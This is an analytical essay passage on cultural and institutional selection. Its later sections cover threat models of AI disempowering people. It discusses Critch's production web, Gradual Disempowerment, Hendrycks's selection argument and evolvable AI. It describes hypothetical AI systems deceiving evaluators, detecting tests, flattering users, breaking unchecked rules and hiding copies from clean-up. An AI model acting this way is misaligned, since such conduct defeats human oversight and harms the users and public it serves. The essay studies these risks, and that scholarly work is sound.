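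This limits variation as well as selection. A village can hardly try out ten sharing rules at once, so people have to look to other villages to see an alternative in use. The results are also hard to judge, because they may take years to appear and the families at the top and bottom of the channel may disagree about whether a rule has worked. Tools are easier to compare. In one experiment that Molho and colleagues describe, successive groups of participants adjusted weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it cover a track faster. The wheels kept getting faster, although the participants never understood why.

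Institutions can also improve quickly when people can compare the results of different rules and switch without persuading anybody else. In other experiments, participants chose between a group that could punish freeloaders and one that couldn't, and they could see what people earned in each. Most eventually moved to the group with punishment, where earnings were higher. Citizens who dislike their tax system can rarely make such a comparison or switch on their own.

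Molho and colleagues' argument is persuasive as theory, but they cite no direct comparison of how fast tools and institutions evolve. The distinction between the two is also less sharp than their title implies. Keyboards and railway gauges are tools, yet their value depends heavily on other users, while the furniture maker's job cards would have worked in a town where nobody else had them. We should expect lock-in wherever a form's value depends on how many others use it, whether it is a tool or an institution.

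### Random copying

Lock-in requires some benefit from doing what others do, but copying alone can make a form universal without any such benefit. In the neutral model, which anthropologists borrowed from genetics, each of $N$ people copies someone chosen at random from the previous round or, with a small probability $\mu$, invents something new. No variant is better than another, and common variants are copied more often only because more people have them.

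Suppose 100 workshops start with 100 different job cards and nobody invents another. Each card has a 1% chance of eventually being used everywhere, which takes about 200 rounds on average. Someone who saw only the end result might wrongly credit the winning card's spread to some advantage. If people keep inventing new variants, the population never becomes permanently uniform, but two people picked at random will have the same variant with probability of about $1/(1+2N\mu)$. For 250 people ($N$) and an invention rate ($\mu$) of 0.4%, that probability is one in three.

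Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, simulated this process and found that it produces a few extremely popular variants and many rare ones. The proportion of variants with $v$ copies falls roughly as $1/v^{\alpha}$, a power law, and $\alpha$ rises slightly with $N\mu$. A power law also fitted the 4,275 female and 1,219 male first names in a sample of 6.3 million Americans from the 1990 census. Given the greater variety of female names, the model predicts that $\alpha$ will be 0.13 higher for women than for men. In separate records of baby names, the difference was 0.14.

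The same pattern appeared in 35 decorative motifs on pottery from early farming villages in western Germany, and in the patents that new patent applications cited. Bentley and colleagues concluded that cultural and economic choices are often value-neutral. This is believable for names but less so for patents, since inventors often cite earlier work because they have used it. Like the logistic curve, a power law can come from several processes, including some in which quality matters, so a good fit doesn't show that people copied at random. Stephen Shennan, who co-wrote the paper, had reported with J. R. Wilkinson in 2001 that the later German pottery was more varied than random copying would produce, perhaps because potters had come to like novelty.

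The model is more useful when a change is too large for it to explain. If a variant has a share $x$, random copying typically changes that share by about $\sqrt{x(1-x)/N}$ in one round. If half of 200 states have a form, this is 3.5 percentage points a round, so a change of 11 points over ten rounds would be unremarkable. For the power loom, $N$ should be the number of people making decisions rather than the number of looms. If a thousand manufacturers had copied each other at random once a year, luck would have moved the loom's share by at most about 8 points in a typical 25-year period. Allen's figures show its share of the cloth rising by 85 points, from 10% in 1820 to 95% in 1845.

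*Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds* (Herzog, Bentley and Hahn, 2004) applied a model of random copying to 50 years of American data. The model explained the overall pattern, but a few breeds rose or fell too sharply to fit it. People were therefore not choosing those breeds by random copying, though this doesn't mean the dogs were better, because a popular film about a breed could have the same effect.

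### Hanson's claim that norms now drift

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, believes selection among whole cultures has nearly stopped. He argues that the world once had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of them poor and many short-lived. Nations absorbed these into a few hundred national cultures, and the world's elites now largely share one. Cultures now rarely die out, because of wealth and peace. But the economy keeps changing people's circumstances, and activists change norms for reasons that have little to do with whether a society will last. Harmful norms can therefore accumulate, and his main example is falling birth rates.

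According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a forum post about a talk Hanson gave in 2024, he starts from the biological claim that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and holds that the same is true of cultures. On this view, a world with only a few cultures loses the more important kind of evolution, however much each culture changes internally.

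Hanson thinks differences in fertility are the main selection pressure left, and that they take centuries to work. He suggests in *Our Big Oops* that a fast-growing minority could take over the world, as Christians took over the Roman Empire, but that its descendants would become rich and peaceful and begin to drift too. Some people don't care whether their culture is adaptive, and he replies that a lineage that dies out can't achieve the other things they care about.

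By "drift", Hanson means only that nothing steers changes in norms towards norms that last. Critics object to the word because people who campaign for a new norm are not choosing at random, but this is mostly a dispute about words. A more important objection is that some old norms may have solved problems that no longer exist, in which case a society that drops them is adapting. For example, a strict rule about sharing grain has less value once nobody is likely to starve.

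The best-supported part of Hanson's argument is that cultures and states now die less often. Very few states have disappeared by violence since 1945. But this doesn't show that selection used to keep norms in good order. By the estimates of Soltis and his colleagues, group extinction was too slow to do that even in New Guinea, so many customs were probably drifting in Hanson's sense long before modern wealth and peace. The danger he describes may therefore be real but older than he thinks. Copying between groups is faster than extinction, and global communication has made it easier while also reducing the variety that selection needs.

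### Three tests for a claimed case

Anyone who claims that selection replaced one form with another should first find out whether the old form's users shrank or converted, and if they converted, why. Selection in the wide sense includes conversion because the new form works better, but not conversion because a ministry or a professional body insists on it.

The second test is whether performance predicted adoption at the time. The timing matters because winning can itself make a form better. Arthur suggests that petrol cars gained a small lead over steam cars in the 1890s and that decades of development then went into petrol engines. Comparing the two in 1950 would therefore reveal little about why petrol won. A useful study would directly measure the performance of many adopters and non-adopters before the outcome was settled. Tolbert and Zucker's study of cities covered many of both in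 that period, but it did not measure their performance directly.

Finally, the pattern should be one that random copying is unlikely to produce. This test matters most for small populations, such as the set of states, and for things with no obvious function, such as names. Passing it rules out luck but not lock-in, coercion or fashion, so it can't replace the second test.

The cases so far come out very differently:

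| Case | Did old users shrink or convert? | Did performance predict adoption at the time? | Does the pattern beat random copying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming in most of Europe | Mostly shrank | Unclear: farmers multiplied, but the reason is uncertain | Very likely |
| Power loom in cotton | Unknown without records of firms | Yes: adoption followed wages and costs | Yes, easily |
| Civil service reform | Converted | Partly before 1915, hardly at all later | Not tested |
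| QWERTY in the 1890s | Manufacturers converted | No good evidence | Not tested |
| American first names | Parents choose afresh | No performance to measure | No, on the whole |

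## Competition that favours organisations with fewer humans

A firm that hands work to AI systems may be able to charge less or respond faster than a rival that pays people to do it. If so, firms with few staff could become more common, as mills did in British weaving. The competitors are still firms, states and cultures, which vary in how much they leave to machines. Some writers on AI argue that this competition could leave people with no say in how the economy or the government runs, even if nobody wants that.

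### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, imagines a case of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Software companies first sell "management assistants", which read a firm's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers then discover that the software can direct their staff for them. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so companies in nearly every industry adopt the software.

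The most automated firms close deals fastest and start to trade mainly with one another. Builders, utilities, materials suppliers and robot-run workshops form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside firms. One of these firms develops software that can also do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, most of the web's human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

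Each firm in the web is, loosely speaking, maximising production, but its real objectives are whatever its software learned during the early boom, and nobody can read them. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether their firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Courts can do little, because competition law is based on harm to consumers and goods have never been cheaper. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the web for basic needs and can't shut it down. It gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but its machines don't.

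Critch then changes the details, but the ending is the same each time. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, so the strict countries relax their rules or lose importance. In a much faster version, self-running trading programs give away houses and cars, which prevents opposition.

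Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same outcome whichever actors carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process on course, because a firm that keeps its human managers loses its customers to another firm. Critch concludes that making one AI system or one company safe would not be enough, and that easing the competitive pressure might be simpler than persuading each participant to resist it. He doesn't think all such processes are bad. For example, he endorses a proposal for private regulators to compete at finding ways to control AI risks.

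This is a good description of how selection works, since the replacement of the handloom did not depend on any particular mill-owner. But the variants are weak evidence that the outcome is robust, because Critch chose the ending himself and varied who did what while keeping competition strong. A reader who admired the post objected in the comments that it assumes much of the economy always makes the most efficient change, when large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may rebel. The evidence on firms supports this objection. Markets select only weakly for productivity, and the Indian textile firms that stored yarn in heaps stayed in business for years, so human managers might also last a good while.

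### Whether competition alone would do the harm

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a deeper objection in the same discussion. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system or institution acts in the interests of the people it is meant to serve. If every firm's AI systems did what its shareholders wanted, the firms could still automate just as fully, join the same web and produce just as efficiently. Competition would determine how they made things, but the shareholders could still decide what to do with the proceeds. If drinking water ran short, machines working for people would work to secure it.

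On this view, the disaster in Critch's story comes from AI systems that don't serve their owners, which would be dangerous even without competition. Christiano wrote a similar story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), but he presents it as what might happen if alignment turns out to be hard.

Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that competition weakens it. In his example, an automated chief executive meets its board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company, so the board tells the executive to carry on without them, knowing that it will follow their wishes less closely. Every board would prefer all boards to keep the meetings, but none wants to be the only one. Small imperfections also add up, so a system that gets each decision right 99.99% of the time is almost certain to get some of a million decisions wrong. Christiano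 answered that an AI system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is a central example of misalignment, and is what alignment research is meant to prevent.

Christiano and Critch disagree partly about the meaning of a word, but also about how much growth a firm gives up by staying answerable to people. Christiano thinks it gives up very little. He estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income, where the average is 99%, would lose about half their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is closer to a third, which helps his case. Critch expects such firms to give up much more growth in the early years.

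The size of the penalty determines how quickly firms without board meetings replace the others, and so how long governments have to write rules. By the formula for the odds, if these firms grow one percentage point a year faster than the others, they need about 920 years to go from 1% to 99% of the market. If they grow 50 points faster, they need 18 years.

Carl Shulman argued that a few governments control a large share of the world's economy and have a strong interest in surviving, so trustworthy AI advisers could warn them in time to force a slowdown. Andrew Critch was less confident. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out.

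Christiano seems right that competition alone wouldn't lead automated firms to cause their customers' deaths. But his argument covers only shareholders. Someone who owns no shares and lives on wages gets nothing from an automated firm that serves its owners perfectly, unless the owners or the government choose to share.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, generalises this worry. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people's labour and intelligence to function. It suggests that the second reason may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without that dependence.

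In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People can buy things mainly because they are paid for their work. If AI systems did that work, most people would lose the income that makes it worthwhile to sell to them. Firms also have reasons besides competition to replace workers with AI. They pay taxes on human staff and must follow safety rules for them, but few such taxes or rules apply to software. Young people may also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which would make firms more likely to use AI for that work.

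Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and his co-authors compare a future state that lives on the profits of AI with today's oil states, whose rulers can pay for loyalty without taxing their citizens. The evidence that oil wealth hinders democracy is mixed. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Michael Ross found that since about 1980, oil producers had been less likely than other countries to become democracies. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) studied a much longer period and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make countries more authoritarian.

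Several oil states are generous to their citizens but give them little say in government. Kulveit and his co-authors call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer as they lose influence. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy.

The argument about culture is the most speculative. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to carry them, so a custom that destroyed its community tended to disappear with it. AI systems can write, recommend and learn from texts, so a harmful idea might spread through them whatever it did to people. A mild example is "Sydney", the erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Stories about it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models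 from other companies. However, the loss of communities probably limited harmful customs less than the argument implies, since even in New Guinea groups died out too slowly to remove most of them.

In the Price equation, if firms and states no longer needed healthy, educated people to succeed, the covariance between fitness and wellbeing would fall to about zero. Selection would then stop improving people's lives, but it would not make them worse. For selection to make life worse, looking after people has to put an organisation at a disadvantage, for example by using land for crops that could have held a data centre, or by adding days of waiting for human approval. Kulveit et al. give good reasons to expect such disadvantages but do not estimate their size, and that estimate is also missing from the dispute between Critch and Christiano.

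They also explain why one institution may not be able to rescue another. If wages collapse, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then rely on the government for money, while the government would no longer need their taxes. Companies could also spend their profits on lobbying, as tobacco firms did for decades. And a government that could protect culture from harmful AI content would also have more power over what people read.

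Institutions sometimes correct each other. In 1875, eight years after many working men in the towns gained the vote, Parliament stopped the jailing of workers, although employers had profited from it. But mill and mine owners also needed those men's labour, so this doesn't show that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs.

### Whether people would stand for it

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh are unlikely to come true as written, because the people in them mostly watch and put up little resistance. Jedlička considers both accounts technologically deterministic for the same reason. He also finds that they rely on feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow the process down.

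Jedlička wants such accounts to specify social mechanisms, the recurring processes through which people respond to a technology. One is interpretation. Just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank, public anger over lay-offs may depend less on whether AI caused them than on whom people blame. Another is organised resistance, from the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–12, to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. He adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese government controls companies more tightly, he expects several paths rather than one global decline. The "social singularity" of his title is a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect very powerful AI, and it may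 happen before that AI arrives.

Kulveit and his co-authors had already answered part of this. They doubt that people would necessarily notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They also argue that strikes lose their force once employers have a substitute for the workers, and that police with AI systems could stop a revolt before it grew. If this is right, resistance has to come early, as it did with the screenwriters, who had leverage because studios still needed them.

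Past resistance to labour-saving machines has had mixed results. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only short-lived effects, and the Luddites did not save hand trades in textiles. Yet Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale after English farm labourers smashed them in the 1830s. The machines had saved farmers little money where labour was cheap, so resistance may work best where the new technology offers only a small competitive advantage.

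Jedlička's criticism weakens the claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent" more than it weakens the account of why it might begin. In that account, firms delegate work under competitive pressure, which is a fairly specific mechanism. Neither side has a measure of how strong the pressure is compared with the resistance. His point about countries can also work against him, because selection needs variation. If Europe restrained its firms and America did not, competition between the two could do what Critch described, with the stricter side giving way. Under Dafoe's thesis, this is likely only over the long run and only if the difference in wealth or power is large.

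### Handing over one's own judgement

People may also hand decisions to AI when no rival is pressing them to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude, an AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

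One AI model discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three risks: that the assistant would confirm false beliefs, that the user would leave moral judgements to it, or that the user would let it make personal decisions. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of conversations. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating, though this is a rather lenient test on a four-level scale.

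Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of confirming false beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). For example, the assistant told users that they really were the target of a conspiracy. The other two risks were each severe in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

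These figures measure potential harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%, typically by sending a message the assistant had drafted, which they later regretted. Both rates are probably undercounts, since most people who regret a message don't report it to the chatbot.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This trend is uncertain because the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. More worryingly, users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies use such ratings to train their models, so users may be encouraging behaviour that weakens their own judgement.

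Sharma and colleagues say little about competition between organisations, but they suggest that teams of people and AI systems could outcompete people working alone, even if the people in those teams defer to the AI so much that the work doesn't reflect their values. This could happen, but they measured the highest risk in private life and the lowest in software, where commercial pressure is much stronger.

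### Whether firms that automate grow faster

The clearest precedent for this kind of selection is the adoption of industrial robots. Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo (2020) studied 55,390 French manufacturers, of which 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters paid out a smaller share of their income in wages, but they grew so much that they employed more people. Their competitors shrank, and employment in the industry as a whole fell. Labour's share of income across manufacturing fell by more than the changes inside firms could explain. The rest of the fall, which is the selection term in the Price equation, occurred because the adopters were large and growing faster than other firms.

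Evidence on AI is thinner. Tania Babina and colleagues (2024) measured American companies' investment in AI by the number of AI specialists they employed. Between 2010 and 2018, companies that invested more increased their sales faster and gained market share, but they also took on more staff. This growth came mainly from new products and was concentrated among the largest companies. Because successful companies can afford more specialists, the researchers also compared companies by their existing ties to universities that were strong in AI, and found the same result.

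Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025) found, using US census data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, that adopting AI at first reduced productivity and profits, especially at older businesses, and led firms to shed workers. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 and survived went on to grow faster than others. If the early losses put some adopters out of business, the survivors' growth overstates the advantage of adopting AI.

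Both studies mostly concern older kinds of AI, such as software that predicts demand or inspects parts, and few firms were yet letting such systems run anything. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more recent tools, in work that MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. Writing code was evidently not the main constraint on releases. Downloads are a better measure of a software firm's fitness than lines of code, so a large gain in one task may give the firm hardly any advantage over its rivals. Firms may do better once they reorganise around the tools, as factories did with electric motors, but the improvement would have to show up in sales.

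Even so, AI adoption is spreading quickly. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. The survey question did not change over that period. Closures alone could have produced the rise only if more than a fifth of the firms without AI had shut down in those eight months, and fewer than one in ten American firms close in an ordinary year. New firms that used AI from the start may account for some of the rise, but most of it probably came from existing firms adopting AI. The Census figure also counts companies whose staff occasionally ask a chatbot for help, so it does not measure how many decisions people still make.

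### How to recognise selection

Suppose that in ten years most road haulage firms let software set prices, accept contracts and hire drivers. Selection between firms could have caused this, or managers could have copied a method that worked, or they could have followed a fashion. These explanations predict different things:

| What to look at | Selection between firms | Copying what works | Fashion |
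|---|---|---|---|
| How the industry changed | Firms with few managers grew, and others shrank or closed | Existing firms cut managers | Existing firms cut managers |
| Did delegating more predict later profit? | Yes | Yes | No |
| After poor results | Firms may persist and lose ground | Firms bring managers back | Firms wait until others bring them back |
| Where change came first | Where customers switch easily | Where managers cost most | Where investors and the press were watching |

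Copying what works is still selection in the broad sense, but it leaves more room for choice. A manager who sees how delegation affects the firm can decide that the savings aren't worth it, and the firm will stay in business if the penalty for not delegating is small.

The most useful evidence would come from firms that have the same software but give it different amounts of authority. One haulier might require a manager to approve every contract above £5,000, while another lets the software sign. Researchers would need to follow many such pairs for several years, starting before anyone knew which approach would win, and keep firms that closed in the sample. If the firms that gave software more authority consistently took customers from the others, that would support Critch's claim that competition penalises human oversight. If both kinds grew equally fast, the pressure to remove people would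 have to come from elsewhere, such as investors' expectations. The size of any gap would matter as much as its direction, because it would measure the growth penalty on which Critch and Christiano disagree.

The comparison is harder for governments, because there are few of them and they seldom disappear. One could still check whether states with threatening neighbours hand over more official decisions to AI than equally rich states without them, and whether states cut back on schools, hospitals or voting rights once they rely less on citizens' taxes and military service. Kulveit and his co-authors would expect both. A government that automated most of its offices and kept treating its citizens just as well for a generation would be evidence against them, particularly if it faced strong rivals.

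## Whether AI systems can themselves evolve by natural selection

When firms compete by automating, the AI systems they use compete too. Some versions come to serve millions of users, while others disappear within a year. An AI lineage is a line of AI systems descended from one another by copying, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), distillation or design. If some lineages spread further than others because of their properties, then AI systems themselves are under selection, in the same sense as looms and bakeries. Whether this is dangerous depends on which properties help a lineage spread, and on who or what does the selecting.

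### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known case for worry is a 2023 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Course slides by Hendrycks (2024), also titled *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, condense it into a few lines. Spelled out a little further, the argument runs:

1. AI systems differ from one another in what they can do and how they behave.
2. Developers build new systems from old ones and imitate successful ones, so traits pass to successors.
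3. Companies and armed forces compete, so they keep, copy and give more work to whichever systems get the best results.
4. Selection tends to favour selfish traits, and cooperation evolves only under special conditions.
5. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish, and people will gradually lose control of them.

The first three premises apply Lewontin's conditions to AI, and Hendrycks's main critics accept that AI meets them. Hendrycks adds that buyers can see an AI system's results much more clearly than its methods. Suppose one trading program earns 8% a year within the rules, and another earns 9% by breaking a rule that nobody checks. A firm that looks only at returns will copy the second program.

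Hendrycks bases the fourth premise on biology, where animals mostly help relatives or partners who can repay them. He doubts that either condition would hold between people and machines that surpass them at everything. He also thinks one careful developer can't solve the problem, because less scrupulous systems from other developers could outcompete the well-behaved ones.

The economics blog post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%. It asked why anyone would draw such an extreme conclusion from verbal arguments when biology and economics are full of formal models. This complaint is fair, especially about the fourth premise, which depends heavily on one word.

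### Two meanings of "selfish"

Biologists call a trait selfish if it raises its owner's fitness at the expense of others, whereas in ordinary speech a selfish person cares only about himself. A mother who sits up with a sick child is unselfish in the ordinary sense, yet her devotion helps her genes to spread. We can therefore infer little about motives from a fitness advantage. If people keep and copy the AI systems that seem to care about them, a system that really does care has the advantage, and it is selfish only in the biological sense, which should not worry anyone.

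*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, uses "selfish" in a third sense, to describe any trait that expands AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. For example, an AI system that helps engineers build a cleverer but less understandable successor has behaved selfishly, because people then have less control over what goes on inside the successor. This is a reasonable way to keep track of lost control, but it would also make a satnav selfish if its users forgot how to read a map. Because the definition requires no motive, it doesn't support the idea that machines fight to stay alive.

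A system with selfish motives might pretend to be helpful while people were choosing which systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system needs selfish motives before it has any reason to hide them, so the pretence can't explain where the motives came from. For selection to produce them, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers noticing and reacting, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that. They are right about the origin of the motives, but selection could still preserve selfishness that arose by accident in training, if the tests failed to catch it.

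Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and argues that language models have no drives of their own to hide. A thirsty animal looks for water because animals that didn't left no descendants. A language model has no such history. It takes its goals from the user's request and produces its output for somebody else. This seems right for a chatbot between questions, but less obviously right for an agent that works on one task for days and would fail if somebody switched it off. Boudry and Friederich set aside instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay running, because it does not depend on natural selection.

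### Domesticated machines

Boudry and Friederich mainly object that Hendrycks uses two definitions of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions are so broad that they cover dog breeding, and AI development easily meets them. But the generalisation that selection produces selfish creatures comes from the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Breeders have produced many kinds of meek and obedient dog, because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding.

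Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems have so far been fully domesticated, because developers decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not give rise to GPT-5 by copying itself with slight changes and competing in the wild. AI is therefore far from the paradigm case of natural selection on Godfrey-Smith's dimensions. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking.

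They add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Domestication implies that the result depends on what the breeders want.

Competition might force the breeders of AI systems to select for the wrong traits. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation became much safer while airlines competed hard for passengers. Crashes are public, passengers avoid airlines they don't trust, and regulators and courts add to the cost of an accident. Security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics predicted that competition would erode its standards.

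They concede that AI differs in two ways. It has so many uses that regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, as they can for a reactor, and even its makers don't understand how it works inside. Neither difference would make selection blind, in their view. Farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. (Some of their potatoes turned out poisonous.)

The aviation example is good evidence that competition can favour safety, though this depends on customers being able to see the harm and blame the right company. They can usually do both after a plane crash, but it is harder when a product causes harm by agreeing with them.

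### Selection to please

If people choose which AI systems spread, the systems should become better at getting chosen. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that companies, regulators and customers all push for obedient and helpful assistants, to the point where the assistants become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. Suppose one version of an assistant points out the flaw in a user's business plan and gets a good rating 60% of the time, while another praises the plan and gets a good rating 70% of the time. A company that always keeps the better-rated version will end up with an assistant that flatters users, even though nobody there wanted one. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which suggests that this pressure is real.

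Companies that build products on top of a model can select for other things, such as how long people stay in the conversation or how well a message gets past a spam filter. Boudry accepts this but says the harm comes from human intentions, as with tobacco companies that designed cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible. By his definition that is domestication, even though cigarettes have killed many of the people who chose them.

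His distinction between blind and deliberate selection also omits cases where each choice is deliberate but nobody chooses the combined result. A user who prefers a flattering answer does not intend to make flattery common, just as a customer who bought cheap calico did not intend to ruin the weavers. This kind of selection probably won't produce machines that fight to survive, but it can produce machines that most of their users would, on reflection, rather not have.

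Boudry also cites the policy writer Will Rinehart, who argues that AI companies are racing towards better alignment and points to newer models' higher scores on alignment tests as evidence. That fits the domestication account. But companies can also select for the scores themselves, which would then rise whether or not behaviour improved outside the tests.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published "Evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They use the term for AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which humans set the standard of success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which AI systems copy themselves in an open environment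 and whatever gets copied most becomes common. Boudry and Friederich had called the ecosystem scenario "going feral" and had agreed that it would be gravely dangerous.

Müller and colleagues expect cheating, parasitism and deception under ecosystem conditions, as has happened even in very simple digital worlds. None of these takes much intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an article from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without having a brain. Evolving AI could therefore cause serious trouble well before it matched human intelligence.

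They also think that breeding can go wrong. Farmers selected cows for milk and sugar beet for sugar, traits that don't help a cow or a beet escape, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may help a system escape. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model and keeps the three that write the best code. If the best coders also happen to be the best at detecting when they are being tested, the next generation will be better at that too, although the company never scored it. Boudry replies that chess programs have become vastly stronger over decades without becoming any harder to control. This shows that greater ability need not make a system harder to control, but a chess program can only move pieces, so it is weak evidence about an agent that can run commands on a company's computers.

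Any imperfect attempt to stop a self-copying system may also breed resistance, as antibiotics do. If 1,000 copies of a program were loose on the internet and 10 were good at hiding, a clean-up might delete 99% of the ordinary copies but only 10% of the good hiders, leaving about 10 ordinary copies and 9 hiders. That would raise the hiders' share from 1% to nearly half. If the survivors multiplied and faced the same clean-up again, about 99% of the remaining copies would be good at hiding. A perfect clean-up would leave nothing to evolve, and even this imperfect one would remove 98% of the copies the first time, so the danger lies in giving the survivors time to multiply.

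AI could also evolve faster than living things. The institute's article points out that AI systems could inherit improvements acquired during use and design new features instead of waiting for lucky mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. Boudry and Friederich treat such borrowing between lineages as a reason to call AI evolution less Darwinian. Both points can be true, because borrowing mixes the lines of descent, which makes it harder to tell which lineage is winning, but could also quickly spread a useful trick for evading control to all of them.

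### What passes from one system to the next

Which scenario applies today depends on what is actually being copied. *Darwin's LLMs* claims that AI models are replicators, or contain them, and that natural selection is already at work on them. That is true in Dawkins's broad sense, but several different things spread in different ways:

| What spreads | How it spreads | Who decides at present |
|---|---|---|
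| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | As a file, copied exactly | The developer, or anyone who downloads weights published openly |
| Fine-tuned versions and adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour) | Somebody alters a copy and shares it | Companies, researchers and hobbyists |
| Distilled behaviour | A new model trains on an older model's answers | Whoever trains the new model |
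| Prompts, skills and memories | As text, shared by users or saved by an agent for later | Users and companies, and to some extent the agents |
| Code and tools around the model | Programmers and AI systems copy and rewrite them | Mostly whoever approves the changes |

Selection can do little with exact copies of a model's weights, because identical files don't vary. Variation arises when somebody trains or alters a model. Distillation copies a model much less faithfully. The new model learns to give similar answers but develops its own weights, much as the clerk in the furniture maker's spin-off reproduced the job cards without having the same brain as the old clerk.

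Prompts and memories vary the most and are very easy to copy. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point to a recent system called Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory while it works. They would ask of any such system whether it can make new instances of itself, whether its changes last, what produces the changes, what rewards them, and what the system can reach in the outside world. They summarize the issue well with the question "Can this system become a lineage?" An agent that improves its notes for a week and is then deleted has no descendants, but its notes do if its owner gives them to the next agent. The owner then acts as a breeder of the notes.

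By this standard, most AI today has many breeders. Müller and colleagues say that where anybody can copy and modify published models, the result looks more like an ecosystem than like animal breeding. Boudry answers that dogs and medieval crops also came from thousands of separate breeders with different tastes, and that such variety makes it less likely that one dangerous type will win everywhere. He is probably right about the average model. But a type can do damage without winning everywhere, and with many breeders, no single one can end a bad line, because it survives as long as any of the others keeps it.

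### How near the danger is

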